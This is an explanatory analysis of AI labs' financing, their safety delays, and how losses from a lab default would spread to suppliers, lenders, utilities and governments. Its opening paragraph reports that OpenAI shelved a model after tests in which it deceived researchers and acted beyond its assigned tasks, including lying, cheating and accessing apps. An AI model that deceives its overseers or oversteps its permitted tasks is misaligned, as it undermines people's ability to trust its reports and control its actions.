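On 28 September 2026, while it was trying to raise $30bn, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which is what its business customers were paying for.

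This is good evidence that a lab seeking money can still put safety first. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, put GPT-6.1 Sol on sale two days later, and still had more than $100bn in cash. An agent that deceives its users could also have driven business customers away.

Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Mowshowitz had inferred from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down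 on its own. The delay is evidence against that inference, at least for a slowdown lasting weeks.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay did not affect any product on sale. It may have freed compute for paying customers. The delay came less than two weeks after an IPO that raised more than $81bn, when Anthropic could easily afford to wait. Amodei proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, but Anthropic is itself trying a wait of only 14 days.

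| Decision | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its commitments to pause alone, February 2026 | The policy changed, and Anthropic pointed to competitors | That the need for revenue or investors caused it |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model fell short in safety tests while OpenAI was raising money | That OpenAI would do the same with little cash left |
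| Anthropic tells investors that capabilities may outrun safety measures, October 2026 | The warning is in its prospectus | That it will release models too early |
| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | The delay is at least six weeks | That the delay costs it revenue |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a leading lab can counteract this by setting an example, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. Outsiders can't verify the forgone revenue from Anthropic's accounts, because accounts don't record sales a company chose not to make. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the incentives but objected to leaving the industry to police itself.

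Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some protection if they put safety before profit. According to its prospectus, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people its work affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders would therefore find it hard to sue over a delayed model, but Google and Broadcom could still demand their payments on time.

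## Who bears the losses if a lab cannot pay?

If a lab stopped paying its bills, its shareholders would lose the most money, but the companies in most danger would be those that had borrowed heavily to build its data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could almost certainly absorb the loss of OpenAI's or Anthropic's business. Oracle would struggle, and some younger companies might not survive.

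### Shareholders

Shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy, so they usually lose everything before lenders lose anything. Anthropic was worth about $1.4tn at the end of November 2026, but it had received about $259bn from investors since its founding. The rest of its value came from a rising share price, which can fall even if no one misses a payment.

Many of those shareholders are funds that invest other people's savings. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings mentioning Anthropic that were made to the US stock market regulator between 1 January and 17 July. Most came from investment funds. One fund, Destiny Tech100, had about 18% of its assets in Anthropic.

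A fall in value does more damage to a shareholder that has borrowed to invest. SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and had sold its whole Nvidia stake for $5.8bn while raising money for such investments. In March 2026 it took out a one-year, $40bn bridge loan, mainly to buy more of OpenAI. Such a loan is meant to last only until the borrower finds longer-term funding. OpenAI's listing has since slipped to 2027, so SoftBank may have to refinance the loan before it can easily sell any OpenAI shares.

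Borrowing against the shares themselves is riskier still. Suppose an investor borrows $10bn against shares worth $30bn and promises to keep the loan at no more than half the shares' value. If the shares fall to $16bn, the investor must quickly repay $2bn or hand over more collateral, when other lenders are also nervous.

### Cloud companies

The labs account for a large part of the cloud companies' backlogs, the purchases their customers have contracted to make. The backlog figures in the table come from Cape Fear Advisors for Oracle, Advisor Perspectives (2026) for Microsoft and Fortune (2026) for CoreWeave. The figures for the labs' contracts with Oracle and Amazon come from AIStockWire.

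| Supplier and date of backlog | Contracted future sales, $bn | From the labs, $bn | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, August 2026 | 664 | about 300 (OpenAI) | 45% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | 625 | about 281 (OpenAI) | 45% |
| Amazon, September 2026 | about 578 | up to 248 (both) | 43% |
| CoreWeave, June 2026 | 104 | up to 29 (both) | 28% |

Only Microsoft's share is a reported figure. The other shares are the full value of the labs' contracts divided by each supplier's backlog, so they are too high if a supplier has already delivered some of the computing or left part of a contract out of its backlog.

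A supplier that loses a contract can recover part of its value by renting the equipment to someone else. Suppose a lab agrees to pay $20bn a year for five years and fails after the first. If another customer takes over the capacity at 60% of the price, the supplier loses $32bn of sales over the remaining four years instead of $80bn. A supplier that bought the chips out of its profits would earn less, but one with loan payments of $13bn a year could not meet them from the $12bn it now received, even before paying for electricity.

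Microsoft is close to the first case, with more than $100bn of profit in its 2025 financial year, while Oracle is closer to the second. Oracle's backlog is 9.9 times its annual revenue of $67.4bn, and it expects to spend about $70bn on equipment and buildings in the year to May 2027, after customers' contributions. It plans to raise about $40bn of that from new debt and shares, according to Aesop Academy (2026). S&P and Moody's both put a negative outlook on Oracle's credit rating in July 2025, when it was two steps above junk.

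Oracle has some protection if a lab cannot pay. Aesop Academy reported that most of Oracle's backlog consists of large AI contracts in which customers paid for the chips in advance or supplied their own. If OpenAI's $300bn contract works this way, Oracle has much less of its own money at risk than that figure suggests. The contract's terms are private, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

CoreWeave has become less dependent on OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave's backlog was $55.6bn in September 2025 and that contracts with Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Poolside were driving its growth. OpenAI's contracts, worth $22.4bn, equalled 40% of that backlog but only 21% of the June 2026 backlog. CoreWeave is still vulnerable because it has borrowed against individual contracts, and a new customer's payments may already be promised to a different lender.

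On 8 October, investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was lower than they had thought, and they sold shares in the companies they considered exposed. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% during the day, Oracle's 6%, Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Other news may have contributed, but the order of the falls is what one would expect if investors were worried about suppliers with a lot of debt.

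### Chip lenders and their guarantors

Who loses money on Anthropic's leased chips would depend on Broadcom's guarantee. The table shows how the loss on the first chip vehicle, which raised about $35bn, would be divided. It assumes that Anthropic defaults when the guarantee is at its $29bn maximum, that nobody takes over the lease, and that the junior lenders and the owner, Atlas SP, have been repaid nothing.

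| Chips sell for, $bn | Atlas SP loses, $bn | Junior lenders lose, $bn | Broadcom pays, $bn | Total loss, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 19.0 | 24.3 |

The senior lenders lose nothing in any of these cases, provided that Broadcom can pay. Broadcom generated about $27bn of cash in its 2025 financial year after buying equipment, so it could survive even the worst of these cases. The second vehicle, of $63bn, could leave Broadcom owing much more. If it has guaranteed $71bn across the two vehicles and selling the used chips recovers only a third of that, it would owe about $47bn just after losing one of its biggest customers.

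Broadcom could also hold up to $42bn of Anthropic's notes, which it has agreed to accept in place of cash rent. The notes and the guarantees are unlikely to peak at the same time, because the notes build up as the vehicles pay off their debt. Even so, Broadcom probably has more to lose from an Anthropic default, relative to its size, than any other company.

Google's guarantees are small for a company that could raise nearly $85bn by selling shares in a single quarter. They cover part of the rent that backs $15.2bn of data-centre debt, and Google could use the buildings itself. Banks have taken on some of this risk too. *Anthropic’s $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* (Park, 2026), an AI-written article, described a $1.3bn J.P. Morgan letter of credit behind a $10bn computing contract in Norway. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, which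 declined to comment. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if its client doesn't, so J.P. Morgan would cover the first 13% of the contract.

### Developers

Some data-centre developers have signed contracts thousands of times larger than their annual revenue. Cape Fear Advisors found that Nscale had $103.4bn of contracts at the end of August but $33m of revenue in 2025. Anthropic accounts for up to $44.6bn, or 43%, of those contracts. SB Energy, which is building for OpenAI, reported a backlog of about $439bn and 2025 revenue of $213.5m. It expects to receive about $1bn of that backlog within 24 months.

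The ratios don't predict failure, because any company looks like this before it finishes its first large project. But a developer with almost no other revenue can't keep paying its lenders while it looks for a new tenant. SB Energy postponed its stock market listing in September because investors, who seem to have noticed this risk, would not accept the $50bn valuation it wanted.

A developer's losses depend on when the lab defaults. If a lab fails before construction starts, the developer loses its deposits and planning costs. The worst time is just before the building opens, when the developer has borrowed nearly all the money and collected no rent. Many of the labs' sites will reach that stage in 2027 and 2028.

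### Private credit, insurers and pensions

Private credit funds lend money they have raised from investors such as insurers and pension funds. They often buy the junior debt in AI deals, which has no guarantee. Their share of AI financing rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to an OECD estimate in the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements put their loans to AI-related companies at more than $200bn.

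A single default would probably cost a typical pension fund little. Suppose a pension fund puts $100m into a private credit fund that has 5% of its assets in a lab's junior debt, and that debt loses 60% of its value. The pension fund would lose $3m. If the credit fund had also borrowed 50 cents for every dollar its investors put in, the loss would be $4.5m.

The greater danger is that many investors ask for their money at once. Private loans are hard to sell quickly, so funds limit how much investors can withdraw. The New Arab reported that Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had limited withdrawals by the spring of 2026. These limits prevent forced sales, but an investor that can't withdraw may have to sell other assets.

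Insurers and pension funds also increasingly rely on the same few asset managers, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a summary of work by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They might therefore all try to sell similar assets at once.

### Electricity customers

A utility that builds lines for a data centre has to recover the cost from its other customers if the data centre closes and the collateral the utility holds runs out. The 500 MW site in Ohio from the earlier example has minimum charges of $553m over 12 years. If it closed after five years, it would still owe about $357m. Collateral of $277m would cover 78% and leave $80m, or about $53 for each of AEP Ohio's roughly 1.5 million customers. That amount would be lower if another data centre took the capacity.

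Customers of utilities with weaker rules could pay far more. A small cooperative is especially exposed, because one data centre can use more power than all its other customers combined.

### The telecoms collapse

Such losses can be large, as they were for the telecoms equipment makers that lent to new telephone and internet companies rushing to build networks in the late 1990s. By September 2000 Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised its customers up to $8.1bn in loans and guarantees, about a quarter of its annual revenue.

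One of those customers, Winstar, sold wireless internet connections to businesses. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2bn. Lucent refused to lend more in the spring of 2001, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy that April, owing Lucent about $700m. Lucent's revenue fell from nearly $34bn in the year to September 2000 to $12.3bn two years later, partly because other customers failed or stopped buying and partly because it had spun off some businesses. Its net losses over those two years came to about $28bn. Its Canadian rival Nortel lost $27.3bn in 2001.

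Courts later ordered Lucent to return $188m that Winstar had repaid it, plus interest. US bankruptcy law lets a court reverse some payments that a failing company made to its creditors in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, or in the year before if the creditor was an insider. The courts treated Lucent as an insider because it had so much influence over Winstar. A failed lab's creditors might try the same argument against a supplier that owned part of the lab, but they would have to show that the supplier had used its position to control what the lab did, because owning shares would not be enough.

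The largest suppliers are much stronger financially than telecoms suppliers were in 2001. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $20bn of new investment, which is less than 3% of Amazon's annual revenue. Suppliers mostly buy shares in the labs instead of lending to them, so a struggling lab doesn't have to repay them on a fixed date. Customers are also using the labs' compute, whereas telecoms companies in 2001 were using only a few per cent of the fibre they had laid.

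Broadcom is an exception because its $29bn guarantee on the first chip vehicle alone equals about 45% of its 2025 revenue, a larger share than Lucent's loans and guarantees in 2000. The guarantee is safer than a loan because the chips have some resale value. But a chip is close to worthless after five idle years, while unused fibre could be left in the ground for years until demand caught up.

### What official assessments say

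The IMF became more worried about AI financing during 2026. In April it thought a slowdown in AI investment would have only a "modest" effect on financial stability. By October it listed an AI-driven fall in markets as one of three main risks, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks.

The October assessment examined 14 circular deals made since 2023. Investors, led by the largest cloud companies, put about $300bn of equity into financially weaker AI firms, alongside $650bn of debt, and received promises of $1.4tn in future revenue. That is 68 cents of funding for each dollar of promised revenue. The firms that received the money owe about $320bn of the debt, Stan (2026) reported in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

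The IMF calls the main danger in these deals "wrong-way risk", meaning that an investment loses value just when the investor most needs it. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both a customer that had promised it $110bn and a stake it valued at $238.7bn in September. If Amazon had instead invested in an unrelated company, it could sell those shares to cover the lost sales.

The IMF also tested the world's banks against a severe downturn. Banks with 22% of global banking assets, up from 18% a year earlier, would end up with less capital than regulators require. This result reflects existing weakness at some banks and does not measure the effect of a lab defaulting.

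In July, Bank of England staff modelled a collapse in AI shares. In their scenario, US share prices fall 45% over six quarters, companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe government debt, and UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. About half of the fall in output comes from more expensive credit and about a third from lower share prices, so most of the damage reaches companies and households with no connection to AI.

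British banks would survive, because they had already passed tests against worse conditions. But the scenario assumes that government bond markets keep working, and the staff warned that the consequences could be more serious if those markets came under pressure.

The Bank's reassurance in July was based partly on the small amount of AI debt. The five largest cloud companies accounted for only 3% of outstanding investment-grade debt in US dollars at the end of 2025, but more than 15% of new issues in the first months of 2026, so the reassurance is already weaker.

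The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one part of the system had become more likely to spread. It estimated that the largest cloud companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4tn. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) pointed out that this total includes leases, purchase contracts and guarantees, so it measures what the companies could have to pay, not what they expect to lose. Lower-rated AI borrowers were already paying more to borrow.

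### Would the losses stay contained?

Optimists argue that most of the risk falls on large, profitable companies with plenty of other customers. Evans (2026) made this case in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* for Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon, whose combined backlog had reached $2.33tn by August. The two labs' contracts with those four companies are worth roughly $960bn, or 41% of the backlog. Losing both labs would leave about $1.4tn of orders, which supports Evans' argument for the group but does little to protect Oracle.

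Recent events also support the optimists. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4tn of market value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic are worth together, yet the effects on other markets were limited. Investors also lost heavily in the telecoms collapse, but it did not cause a banking crisis.

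However, neither episode shows what would happen if a borrower defaulted on today's AI debt. Share prices can recover within weeks, as some did in November, but a default forces lenders to take losses and makes them less willing to fund the next borrower. The large cloud companies' free cash flow is also falling as they build more data centres, so they would be absorbing losses from a lab's failure while borrowing heavily themselves.

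The direct losses from one lab's default would therefore probably stay contained. A broader fall in AI shares would be much harder to contain, since AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500. One lab's failure would be more likely to cause such a fall if customers everywhere had stopped spending on AI than if the lab's customers had moved to a competitor.

### Should governments support the labs?

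On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help it finance chips. She described the government's possible role as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". After an outcry, she wrote the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point".

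David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the next day. He argued that the United States had at least five major AI developers, so others would replace any that failed. Altman agreed that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions, and said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which Altman considered different.

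OpenAI had already proposed, in a letter to the White House on 27 October, extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. The credit would be worth about $12bn on $35bn of equipment. It would cost the government money even if every project succeeded, whereas a guarantee costs money only if the borrower defaults.

Supporters of guarantees argue that they would make compute cheaper and help the United States stay ahead of China. The saving would be modest. A $35bn loan repaid over five years costs about $8.9bn a year at 8.5% interest and $8.1bn at 5%, so a guarantee that lowered the rate that far would save about $4bn in total. Taxpayers would take on the risk of default. If there were a 20% chance of a default that left lenders $14bn short, the guarantee would have an expected cost of $2.8bn, and the government would have to pay in a year when it probably had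 many other demands on its budget.

Opponents of government guarantees worry most about moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will bear the losses. A lab with a guarantee could sign contracts based on a more optimistic revenue forecast, and its lenders would have less reason to question that forecast. Private lenders have so far financed the labs' data centres without federal guarantees, so the case for using public money to build more of them is weak. The case is better for chip factories, which take longer to build and would reduce American dependence on Taiwan whichever lab succeeded.

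The government has since supported some of the electricity supply for AI. In November 2025, the Energy Department lent $1bn to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years. The White House pledge of March 2026, by contrast, left the cost of supplying electricity for AI to the technology companies.

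A government that refuses to give guarantees in advance could still intervene in a crisis. It could let a lab's shareholders lose everything but lend to the lab during bankruptcy, so that hospitals, companies and public agencies could keep using its models. Or it could give the lab no help and have the central bank support bond markets, as central banks did in 2020. Either would be easier to defend than rescuing shareholders, but Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high public debt and inflation have left governments with much less room to respond than in earlier crises.
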